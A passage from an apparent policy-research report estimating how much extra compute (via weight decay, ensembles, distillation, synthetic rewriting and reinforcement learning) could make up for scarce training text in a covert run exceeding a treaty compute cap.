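| 500 million | 130 | 18.5 | 18.8 |
| 500 million | 400 | 18.2 | 16.6 |

With strong weight decay, extra compute was still helping on the smaller corpus at k = 530. Using the lower P in the earlier calculation raises the ceiling for 500 million tokens from about k = 160 to about k = 440.

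The benefit of weight decay looks smaller at the scale of a treaty cap. Suppose again that a permitted run of 10^26 FLOP uses up 18 trillion good tokens. If P falls by 70 per cent and nothing else changes, a surplus of k = 10 is worth about 7.5 times the cap's compute with fresh text, up from 6. Nothing changes at k = 30 and k = 100, because the best run reads its text only once. This calculation uses the published constants and favours weight decay, because it ignores the worse loss on a single pass.

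### Masked inputs

Xu and colleagues tried a second kind of regularisation. They trained on each passage twice in the same step, once as written and once with a random share of its tokens replaced by a blank. The model had to predict the next token both times. Because the blanks fell in different places on each pass, the model couldn't rely on recognising the exact passage.

In models that already had strong, individually tuned weight decay, the method lowered the loss on 100 million tokens at every size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, by 0.006 for the smallest and about 0.03 for the two largest. It also helped on computer code, although it had been tuned only on web text. The paper estimates that on 200 to 400 million tokens the gain is worth about as much as having 1.3 times the unique text. The second prediction roughly doubles the compute of each step.

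The evidence that masking improves abilities is weak. The largest reported gain was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 45 to 55 per cent. Guessing would score 50, so the model without masking did worse than chance. Most of the other differences were about two points or less.

Xu and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. Other teams had reported that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in blanks in any order, get more out of scarce text than ordinary models do. With the usual weight decay, Xu and colleagues found this too: at 257 million parameters, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model did better, with a loss of 3.42 against 3.48.

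### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions the developer averages. Suppose two models each read two sentences. One model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.6 in the first sentence and 0.2 in the second, and the other model does the reverse. Each model has an average loss of 1.06. The averaged prediction gives the correct word a probability of 0.4 in both sentences, for a loss of 0.92. The ensemble has a lower loss than either model because the models make different mistakes.

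Kim and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the text. A single model's loss approaches 3.43 as the model grows, but averaging three models of 300 million parameters each gave a lower loss. With more models of that size, the loss would approach 3.34, or 3.27 if each trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay. That change makes each model overfit more, but it also makes the models differ more, so averaging removes much of the harm from overfitting.

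Extrapolating first to infinitely many members and then to infinitely large ones gives an estimated limit of 3.17, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. The best ensemble the team actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match it. If its members followed the team's rule of doubling the epochs, this ensemble used about 11,000 times the compute of one optimal pass.

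Training the ensemble members jointly doesn't work nearly as well. When the team trained ten models together as one, the loss improved by only 0.02 over a single model. They think members have to learn independently to pick up different features of the text, so they doubt that a mixture-of-experts model would get the benefit of an ensemble.

### Distillation

Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one. Distillation avoids this by training a single model, the student, to imitate the ensemble, the teacher. If a sentence in the corpus ends in "mat", ordinary training rewards the model only for predicting "mat". A teacher might assign a probability of 60 per cent to "mat", 20 to "sofa" and 10 to "floor", and a student trained on those probabilities also learns which other words were plausible. A developer can also have the teacher write new text and train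 the student on that.

Kim and colleagues used generated text to distil an ensemble of eight models, each with 300 million parameters, into one student of the same size as each model. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32, against 3.57 for the best single model of that size. The student reached 3.36, keeping 83 per cent of the gain. It trained on 33 billion tokens in all, with nine generated tokens for every real one. Training the student alone took about 5,000 times the compute of one optimal pass over the original 200 million tokens.

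A student can beat a single teacher of its own size. A teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student with a loss of 3.44. The student needed real text as well as the teacher's output, since a student trained only on that output ended at 4.07.

For a covert programme, distillation mainly makes an enormous model or an ensemble practical to run. A state that spent a large compute surplus training one could otherwise barely use it. It would still need the compute to train that teacher before distilling it into a smaller model.

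### A 17.5-fold saving on mathematical text

The result most relevant to MIRI's cap is about specialist text, which runs short long before general text does. Kim and colleagues took Llama 3.2 3B, a base model from Meta, and trained it further on mathematical web text, using only 4 billion of the collection's 73 billion tokens. The table gives the average score on three sets of mathematics problems.

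| Further training | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, standard settings | 30.6 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches, several epochs | 35.8 |
| Ensemble of four such models | 40.4 |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6 |
| 73 billion tokens, standard settings | 39.2 |

The eight-model ensemble beat the single model trained on the whole collection, which the team reports as a 17.5-fold saving in data. The comparison favours the ensemble because it sets eight models against one, and because the team changed only the learning rate for the 73-billion-token run. That run therefore lacked the smaller batches, which alone added four points on the small corpus. On MATH, the hardest of the three sets, the ensemble won by only 0.1 points. Weight decay didn't help in this setting.

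Training the ensemble probably took only modest compute, though. One pass by all eight models processes 32 billion tokens, so a little over two passes would use as much compute as the 73-billion-token run, and 16 passes would use only seven times as much. The extra compute needed to run the ensemble may also be avoidable, because in this experiment a single model made by averaging the members' parameters did slightly better than the ensemble. Averaging failed completely for models trained from scratch.

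A covert run of 10^26 FLOP would train a model of about 900 billion parameters. If a tenth of its training text were mathematical, the run would need about seven times as much mathematics as the largest open collection contains. Training four copies of the model for two more passes each over that collection would take about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the run. Less than half of the 17.5-fold saving in data would need to carry over to cover the shortage. Nobody has tried this with a model anywhere near that size.

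### Slowrun and q0

The company Q Labs runs a public contest, Slowrun, that tests how well compute can substitute for data. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text with as much compute as they like, and the lowest held-out loss wins. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, matched the performance that a standard model would need a billion tokens to reach.

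In *q0*, a later paper, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to build such an ensemble with less compute. Instead of training every member from scratch, they raise and lower the learning rate in two-epoch cycles and save a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the one before it, a form of distillation. They then use a small set of held-out text to decide how much weight each copy gets.

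The table shows their results for models with 1.8 billion parameters. The data multiple is the amount of text that the contest's reference models need to reach the same loss, divided by 100 million. The first two multiples and all the compute figures are this report's own calculations, and the compute figures use C ≈ 6ND.

| Training | Total epochs | Compute (FLOP) | Held-out loss | Data multiple |
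|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1 × 10^18 | 3.80 | 2.3 |
| One model | 4 | 4 × 10^18 | 3.37 | 4.0 |
| Eight separate models (the baseline) | 256 | 3 × 10^20 | 3.05 | 10 |
| q0 | 256 | 3 × 10^20 | 3.00 | 12 |
| q0 | 960 | 1 × 10^21 | 2.99 | 12.9 |

In the first row, one pass by one model is already equivalent to 2.3 times the text, so part of every multiple comes from using a larger model and a better recipe than the reference models had. Relative to that row, the largest run gained a factor of 5.6.

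The row also eases a doubt about very large models trained on a single pass through their text. Xu and colleagues' largest model had reached a loss of only 5.30 this way. A similar run reached 3.80, which suggests that Xu and colleagues' training settings were at fault.

q0 matched the 256-epoch baseline after only 56 epochs, which the paper describes as a 4.6-fold saving. The saving in compute is smaller. Both recipes pass the text through a third of the model's layers five times over, but the baseline does so only in the second half of training and q0 does so throughout. q0 also has to run the previous copy to learn from it. Counting these costs, the saving is roughly 2.5 to 3 times.

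### The exchange rate

One optimal pass over a billion fresh tokens would train a model of 50 million parameters and use about 3 × 10^17 FLOP. The baseline used 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 4.6 × 10^20 with the repeated layers. By this simple comparison, making up for having a tenth of the data takes between 900 and 1,500 times the compute.

This comparison is unfair to the ensemble, because the low-compute run would not reach the same loss. With the constants of either Hoffmann and colleagues or Muennighoff and colleagues, a model of 50 million parameters trained on a billion tokens has a predicted loss of about 3.9, compared with 3.05 for the ensemble. The reference curve takes the best of three model sizes at each amount of text, regardless of compute. By the same constants, a developer with unlimited fresh text would need 6 to 7 × 10^18 FLOP to reach 3.05, so the ensemble used 60 to 80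 times as much compute. The text and tokenisers differ between these studies, so only the order of magnitude is reliable.

In the terms used for covert runs, the baseline had a surplus of about k = 150,000 over one optimal pass through its 100 million tokens, but that surplus was worth about 2,000, or between 1 and 2 per cent of its nominal size. The returns also fall quickly. Raising the data multiple from 4 to 12 took 64 times as many epochs, and raising it from 12 to 12.9 took nearly four times as many again.

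### A surplus of 3 and a surplus of 100

A state with k = 3 has little use for these methods. It needs to train on its text less than twice over, and it loses at most a tenth of its surplus to repetition. Strong weight decay would probably make its model worse, as would splitting the compute among separate models. In Mandal and colleagues' tests with a total of four epochs of training, one model trained for four epochs had a loss of 3.37, two models trained for two epochs each had 3.50, and four trained for one epoch each had 3.69. Saving four copies of a single model during its last epoch and averaging them helped slightly (3.33) and required no extra training.

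A state with k = 100 has more to gain, but it still has far less compute than these methods need to work best. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, repeating the Slowrun baseline on all 18 trillion tokens would take about 10^31 FLOP, a thousand times the state's 10^28. The table shows what k = 100 would be worth in this case under three assumptions, again using Muennighoff and colleagues' constants for fresh text.

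| Assumption | Fresh-equivalent factor at k = 100 |
|---|---|
| One very large model, one pass | 18 |
| Masked inputs add 1.3 times the data and take half the compute | 22 |
| Tuned weight decay adds 2.1 times the data at no extra compute | about 60 |

I think the lower two figures are more likely. The last row assumes a 2.1-fold saving at a tenth of the surplus it took in the original experiment, which was about 1,100. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, there is still enough general text for a run with k = 100, so the methods would matter mainly for mathematics and other specialist subjects.

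### How far the results extend

Of these teams, Lovelace and colleagues trained strongly regularised models from scratch on the largest corpus, 6 billion tokens, which is a three-thousandth of 18 trillion. The largest corpus used for ensembles was Kim and colleagues' 1.6 billion tokens. Kim and colleagues argue that the savings should persist at larger scale. They repeated their experiments on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the loss of all three recipes (standard, regularised and ensemble) fell at nearly the same rate as the corpus grew, towards nearly the same floor. If the rate and floor are identical, the saving in data is the same at any corpus size.

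But their fitted floors range from 1.89 to 1.96. Extrapolated to 18 trillion tokens, the standard recipe's loss would be only about 0.13 above its floor, so a 0.07 difference between floors could double the saving or wipe it out.

Later work hasn't closed the gap. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) drew on pools of about 60 billion tokens for its main experiments, but its test with scarce data trained a 135-million-parameter model on 262 million tokens.

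Tuning is also difficult. To confirm each best setting, Kim and colleagues trained models with slightly higher and lower learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs, which takes about seven full runs. When they applied the best weight decay for their smallest model to larger ones, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. A state with only enough surplus compute for one large run could not tune this way and would have to extrapolate from small runs. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, fitted rules for this extrapolation and checked them on runs with up to 12 times the compute. This is progress, but a covert run would be many thousands of times larger than their experiments.

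Most of the evidence is also about loss. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble scored 9 per cent higher than their best unregularised model on three sets of simple questions about science and everyday physics. On the same three sets, the Slowrun baseline averaged 64.4 per cent and the largest q0 run 66.0, with a standard error of about one point on each set. Mandal and colleagues convert these scores into data multiples of 12 and 16, but at this level an extra 1.4 points corresponds to 400 million more tokens on their reference curve, so small errors in the scores become large errors in the multiples. None of these question sets tests abilities like those a treaty would be meant to prevent.

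### The capped party's use of the same methods

A developer that respects the cap can also use all of these methods, and can use them at full strength where data is scarce enough. The Tamil model described earlier had 39 billion unique tokens, and one optimal pass over them takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. MIRI's cap would let its developers openly use 2,000 times as much compute as that pass. A covert state with k = 100 could use 200,000 times as much, but by the Slowrun figures this would raise the value of the text only about threefold. By Kim and colleagues' exponent, that would remove about a quarter of the avoidable loss.

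When the permitted run has only enough compute for one pass over its text, the two sides are less evenly matched, because only the cheater has the extra compute that ensembles and distillation need. Better settings and recipes that need less compute help both sides. For example, q0 reached the baseline's loss with 2.5 to 3 times less compute. Such improvements leave k unchanged but let a permitted run produce a better model than expected when the treaty was written. MIRI set its cap below the frontier partly to allow for algorithmic progress, and these gains would use up some of that margin.

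## Making and improving training text with compute

A developer with spare compute can also run existing models to make more training text, or to pick out the best of the text it already has. Text that a model wrote or rewrote, such as the teacher's output in distillation, is called synthetic data.

In rewriting, a model restates a real web page in another form. In generation from prompts, it receives only an instruction, such as a topic and a type of reader, and writes from what it learned in training. A model can also grade existing pages so that the developer can keep the best.

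These methods already supply a large part of some corpora. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI made more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for one model. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web pages, 1 trillion were in languages other than English, and 800 billion were code. DeepSeek's whole V4 corpus is about four times the size of this synthetic set.

### Rewriting the web step by step

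Earlier teams had prompted GPT-3.5 to write billions of tokens of textbook-like prose. This method needs a large model to supply the facts, and the prompts determine which subjects the text covers. Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) avoided both problems in *Rephrasing the Web* by taking the facts from web pages.

They took passages of up to 300 tokens from C4, the web collection that Muennighoff and colleagues also used, and had Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, paraphrase each one. They kept the passages short because the model tended to lose information when it rewrote longer ones. They used one prompt for good English like Wikipedia's and another for questions and answers. They then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on equal parts rewritten and original text, keeping the originals because a model also has to cope with the typos and stray symbols of real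 pages.

The 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 49.4 per cent on eight general tests when trained on 85 billion real tokens and their rewrites. It averaged 47.4 per cent when trained on the same real text alone, and 47.3 per cent when trained on twice as much real text. TinyLlama, a model of similar size that other developers trained for three epochs on a trillion tokens, also scored 47.4 per cent.

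A gain of two points is modest, and about two fifths of it came from one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On two of the paper's other tests, every model scored about 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

Rewriting also made the loss on C4 slightly worse, because half the model's training text was of a different kind. On 21 other kinds of text, perplexity improved by 10 to 50 per cent, depending on the comparison. A scaling law fitted to one source of text therefore can't be used to estimate how many fresh tokens the rewrites were worth.

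How the text is varied matters. When Maini and colleagues trained a small model on about ten passes through 1.5 billion tokens, swapping words for synonyms and deleting words at random both did much worse than rewriting the text.

### A pipeline from 2026

For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens to find out which choices matter. In most experiments, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half from original web pages and half from rewrites by Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The table gives the average score on 12 tests, in per cent.

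| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb pages with low grades | 8.8 |
| FineWeb pages with high grades | 11.8 |
| DCLM, a filtered web collection | 13.8 |
| High-grade pages, half rewritten as extracts of their facts | 11.8 |
| Half rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Half rewritten as questions and answers | 14.6 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Half rewritten as mathematical word problems with solutions | 15.3 |

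Every run used the same number of tokens, so the last row means that word problems made from web pages were more useful than the same number of tokens of fresh pages of equal quality. Part of the gain may come from practice with the format of the tests, which include school mathematics problems and questions about tables.

The model that generates the rewrites could be small. Training on rewrites by a 270-million-parameter model gave a score of 13.8, compared with 15.3 for a 1-billion-parameter model and 14.8 for a 27-billion-parameter model. The pattern held when the models being trained had up to 6.2 billion parameters. Niklaus and colleagues then used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens, and report generation costs up to 30 times lower than those of earlier methods.

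The first two rows show the value of grading. Both are FineWeb pages sorted by a classifier trained on Llama 3 70B's ratings of how educational a page is. Reading all 130 trillion tokens of Common Crawl with a model of that size would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 20 times MIRI's cap but only 0.2 per cent of a covert run of 10^28 FLOP. Nobody has measured how much better the large model would be at grading than a small classifier.

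### What it costs to make a token

Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters in the generator. This is a third of the compute needed to train on a token, because generation uses only the forward pass. A model with 30 billion active parameters therefore uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens, which is 60 per cent of a cap of 10^24 FLOP but 0.6 per cent of a cap of 10^26. Rewriting can take twice as much compute, because the generator also has to read the source. A generator with 1.7 billion parameters uses about 3 × 10^22 FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens.

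The FLOP count understates the chip time needed to generate text. Maini and colleagues used about 25,000 GPU-hours to generate 85 billion tokens. They estimated that training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes 6,000 GPU-hours, though their stated speed implies nearly 11,000. By the FLOP formulas, generation should have taken between half as much compute as training and the same amount. Using the higher training figure, generation took two to five times as much chip time as the FLOP count suggests. However, a developer has to generate the text only once and can then train many models on it.

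Even so, generation takes only a small share of the compute in a large covert run. Suppose that training at a cap of 10^26 FLOP uses up all 18 trillion good tokens. A state with a surplus factor of k = 100 would want about 165 trillion more. A 30-billion-parameter generator could write them for about 10^25 FLOP, a thousandth of the state's compute.

The MIRI draft probably doesn't count making or improving training text towards its limits. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, and writing text doesn't change them. The draft also lets states keep running existing models on monitored chips.

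It does offer some control over the use of the text. Its list of methods used to create frontier models includes "data generation", and the inspectors who review the data of runs above 10^22 FLOP could refuse a run that relied on a technique they had not approved. If they allowed it, a law-abiding developer could use several times the cap's compute to improve the text for a run at the cap. The text could even come from models that developers trained above the cap before the treaty took effect.

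### Why rewriting adds no new facts

A rewritten page depends only on the source page, the generator and some random choices. If a page gives the length of a river but not its depth, a rewrite can turn the length into a question or a table. If the generator doesn't already contain the depth, any figure the rewrite gives for it can be right only by chance.

Maini and colleagues conclude that synthetic data "can not impart 'new knowledge'" and only speeds up training. Their TruthfulQA result may be a small exception, because they think the generator may have corrected misconceptions as it paraphrased. Any such corrections came from the generator's own training text, so they would add no new knowledge if a state had trained its generator on the same corpus as its covert model.

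Rewriting can lose facts too. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes using a generator to turn web documents into encyclopaedia articles, which averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for typical documents in the source collection.

Rewriting text still helps because models extract only part of what it contains on each pass. A model has more ways to learn a fact that appears as a statement, a question and a table entry. Generated text can also state what follows from known facts. A model that works through a mathematical problem may write down a result that isn't in any existing text, but a person or program has to check it. Such checks can also provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

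### Model collapse

If a developer trains each new model on the previous one's output, quality can fall with each round. Researchers call this model collapse. Maini and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and colleagues on language models, and by Alemohammad and colleagues on generative models more broadly, who saw severe collapse after more than five rounds.

When each model is trained only on text written by the previous one, rare facts can disappear. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is about 37 per cent. If none does, a model trained only on those documents cannot recover it. Each round loses more rare material, and the generator's mistakes accumulate.

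The standard reply is that developers can keep the real text. If every round includes the original corpus, each new model can still learn the rare fact, and errors cannot build on each other without any correction.

Experiments with a single round of generation support this. In Kim and colleagues' distillation test, a student model trained only on its teacher's output did much worse than one also trained on real text. When Maini and colleagues left out real text, their models became much worse at predicting several kinds of document, including books and philosophy papers.

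Collapse is therefore a small risk for a covert programme that keeps its corpus and uses a generator trained mostly on human writing. Mixing in real text prevents the damage but doesn't make the synthetic text as useful as fresh text.

### How much a rewritten token is worth

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) measured this value directly in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens, then added up to 120 billion repeated or rewritten tokens. A 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the rewrites, up to 16 versions of each document. The work took more than 250,000 H100-hours, not counting the compute used to generate the rewrites.

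Writing U for the fresh tokens and S for the added ones, their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U + η·S)^β

Here η (eta) is the worth of an added token, from 1 for as good as fresh to 0 for useless. As S grows, η falls, and the total value of the added tokens levels off at R* times U. Muennighoff and colleagues had treated this ceiling as a constant, 15.4 for repeated text. Qin and colleagues found that it shrinks as the model grows and as the fresh tokens per parameter increase:

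R* = K·(U/N)^ρ·N^σ

For repetition, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. For rewriting, ρ = −1.52 and σ = −1.30, so the value of rewrites falls much faster. The table applies the published constants to models with 20 fresh tokens per parameter. The last two rows lie far outside the range of the experiments.

| Parameters | Most that repeats can add, in fresh passes | Most that rewrites can add |
|---|---|---|
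| 30 million | 14 | 35 |
| 100 million | 8 | 7 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| 900 billion | 0.2 | less than 0.001 |

Rewriting may still help at the scale of a treaty cap, although the law from Qin and colleagues implies that it doesn't. They say that rewriting becomes ineffective from about 7 billion parameters. But the law seems to underestimate the value of repetition at 8.7 billion parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model of that size on the same 44 billion tokens four times. The law predicts that the four passes were worth 2.7 passes over fresh text, while the measured loss implies about 3.3. Part of the decline in rewriting's benefit may also come from using the same 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite the text for every model size, since its rewrites would help a tiny model more than one nearly its own size.

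*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports a different result with a system called SynPro. Its developers trained models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters on two unique tokens per parameter, a tenth of the usual 20. They used reinforcement learning to train text generators to write faithful and useful versions of each document. When a model stopped improving, they updated the generators to focus on material it had not yet learned.

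They report that rewriting gives 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repetition. At the two larger sizes, models trained on rewritten text also beat those trained on an equivalent amount of unique text. Under Qin and colleagues' law, rewriting should have done slightly worse than repetition at 2 billion parameters.

SynPro's ratio of two unique tokens per parameter is what a state would face at k = 100 if its text ran out at the cap and it divided the extra compute evenly between model size and training tokens. It would then have ten times the parameters but the same unique text. The experiment therefore closely matches that case at small scale, though its model is several thousand times smaller than the 9-trillion-parameter model such a state would train.

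Some of the largest reported gains are in training speed. According to Qin and colleagues, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) found that a mixture with about 30 per cent rewritten text sped up training 5 to 10 times. Faster training is most useful to a developer that is short of compute. Under a treaty, that is the party obeying the cap, so such a gain would narrow the cheater's lead if inspectors allowed the method.

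### Training first on text that isn't language

A program can produce unlimited sequences without any model or source text. Some researchers briefly train a new model on such sequences before training it on language, hoping it learns general skills such as tracking long-range dependencies. They call this pre-pretraining.

One kind of sequence consists of brackets, where every opening bracket must eventually be matched by a closing one. Another comes from a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all update at each step by the same rule, based on their neighbours. The researchers use a small random neural network as the rule and write out the successive grids as tokens.

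*Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Across four mixtures of text at each of the three smaller sizes, a 500-step warm-up on brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points in 9 of the 12 cases. A warm-up on ordinary text changed little. At 3 billion parameters, the bracket warm-up saved at least 21 billion tokens of later training, which would be about a fifth of the longest run. The benefit appeared only with warm-up tasks that improved the model's recall of earlier passages, and it vanished when the later training included no web text.

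Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, reached a less favourable result by counting the compute used on artificial data towards a fixed total. In the case with the least real data, each method had 100 million real tokens and 10^18 FLOP, about 330 times the compute of one optimal pass. They gave up to 10 per cent of the compute to artificial sequences and searched for the best model size each time. Using all the compute for repeated passes over the real text gave a lower loss than any of the artificial curricula.

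When the artificial training was added to the normal budget, it helped at 50 and 100 million real tokens, but the benefit had disappeared by 1 billion. Stern and colleagues also reproduced an earlier 5.4 per cent improvement in perplexity from cellular automata, then found that better starting values for the model's parameters closed the gap. They note that Yamaguchi's team kept the starting values fixed and claimed gains on benchmarks, not in loss.

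Both sets of results may be right, because they measure different things. But the comparison at equal compute matters more for a state short of text, and repetition did better in that comparison. Even if the saving of a fifth carried over to a run on 18 trillion tokens, it would be equivalent to having a quarter more text.

### How far synthetic text raises the supply

For a state at its data limit, the value of synthetic tokens depends on how many fresh tokens they replace. The table assumes a cap of 10^26 FLOP and 18 trillion good tokens, all of which a permitted run already uses. It gives the fresh-equivalent factor, calculated with Muennighoff and colleagues' constants for fresh text. No source applies these figures to a treaty.

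| Assumption | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text is worthless | 6 | 18 |
| One synthetic token per real one, worth half a fresh token | 7 | 27 |
| One synthetic token per real one, as good as fresh | 9 | 42 |
| As many as the best run needs, all as good as fresh | 10 | 100 |

The top row extends Qin's law to 900 billion parameters, and the bottom row uses SynPro's result at 2 billion. Neither extrapolation deserves much trust. The middle rows seem more likely, and they would mean that synthetic text raises the effective supply to 1.5 to 2 times its original size. That increase would hardly matter at k = 10 but could roughly double the value of the surplus at k = 100.

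The supply might grow further if rewriting made poor pages usable. Most of the indexed web is too poor to train on without rewriting, but it contains facts that the good part lacks. Niklaus and colleagues found that the quality of the source pages made little difference once they mixed the rewrites with good original text. This is encouraging for a state with only bad text left, but their benchmark scores may depend mostly on the format of the rewrites and hardly at all on what the pages were about. In that case, the result doesn't show that the model learned the extra facts.

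Under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP, synthetic text would matter mainly for specialist subjects, where text runs short first. Elementary mathematics text is easy to make in bulk. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 1.7-billion-parameter model could turn ordinary web pages into a trillion tokens of word problems for about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. That is more than twice the size of MegaMath, the large open mathematical collection. Advanced mathematics is harder to produce this way, because a small model that paraphrases web pages has no advanced material to work from.

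## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Repeating, regularising and rewriting get more out of a fixed stock of text. A state can also use surplus compute for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which need very little text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. In longer reasoning, the developer leaves the finished model unchanged and uses more compute on each question, by letting the model write out more working or by running many copies.

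### How attempts become training data

Suppose a model writes 16 solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. A correct solution scores +1 and a wrong one −1. If four are correct, the average score is −0.5, so the correct solutions are 1.5 above average and the wrong ones 0.5 below. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct solutions and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones, in proportion to these differences. People supply only the problem and its answer, perhaps a hundred tokens, while the model often writes more than 10,000 tokens per attempt.

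If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Training therefore needs tasks that the model can solve some of the time.

Reinforcement learning also gives the model much less feedback than pretraining does, with a single reward for thousands of tokens instead of a correction at every token. Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that it provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

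### Returns to reinforcement-learning compute

The most careful public measurements come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study led from Meta that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of its runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The team held back 1,000 of the problems and measured the pass rate, R, which is the share of attempts at them that were correct. It followed an S-shaped curve:

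R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and C_mid is the compute that delivers half the possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is, and was about 2 for the team's best recipe. With B at 2, a run gets 90 per cent of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 99 per cent at ten times, so compute beyond that adds almost nothing.

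The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of its longest run, and it correctly predicted the results up to 100,000. The curve's ceiling was a pass rate of 0.645. A power law, the form that pretraining follows, wrongly predicted a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data.

Fixing numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 for one earlier recipe, and allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also helped. The largest gain came from a bigger model. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters overtook the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

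Ord estimated returns at much larger scale from charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models o1 and o3. On AIME, a competition mathematics exam, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33 to 66 per cent. Across o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26 to 88 per cent. Each tenfold increase therefore added about 15 points in the middle of the range.

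These gains continued over a far wider range of compute than Khatri and colleagues' curve allows. With B = 2, a run on that curve goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its possible gain as compute increases ninefold. One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI kept adding tasks and improving its methods as it scaled up, but it hasn't published enough detail to confirm this.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that Ord's data are too limited for firm conclusions. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, and Ord read his slopes off a handful of points. Better algorithms also make the curve steeper. Epoch AI notes that Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older method, though at much lower compute.

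More recent evidence is mixed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), a developer's account of its own product, reports that the model's success rate on training tasks grew linearly with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning steps, and that accuracy on unseen tasks also rose smoothly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to two runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, then nearly doubled the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed close to the line, while the one that included some coding problems began to level off towards a ceiling.

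### The share of training compute

Early gains from reinforcement learning took little compute because it started from a tiny base. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, or 3.75 per cent of the pretraining compute. They also note that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and similarly from Grok 3 to Grok 4, two models from xAI.

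Ord uses o1 and o3 to illustrate how reinforcement learning affects total training compute. If reinforcement learning grew from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute, the total rose by only about a tenth. By July 2025, an xAI chart suggested that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. The coding company Cursor seems to have gone further. It disclosed that it used more compute on post-training its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining it, according to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog and so a weak source.

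OpenAI's models may be the best example of progress without new pretraining. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone. A state with no new text would be trying to do roughly the same thing.

### Tasks, environments and checkers

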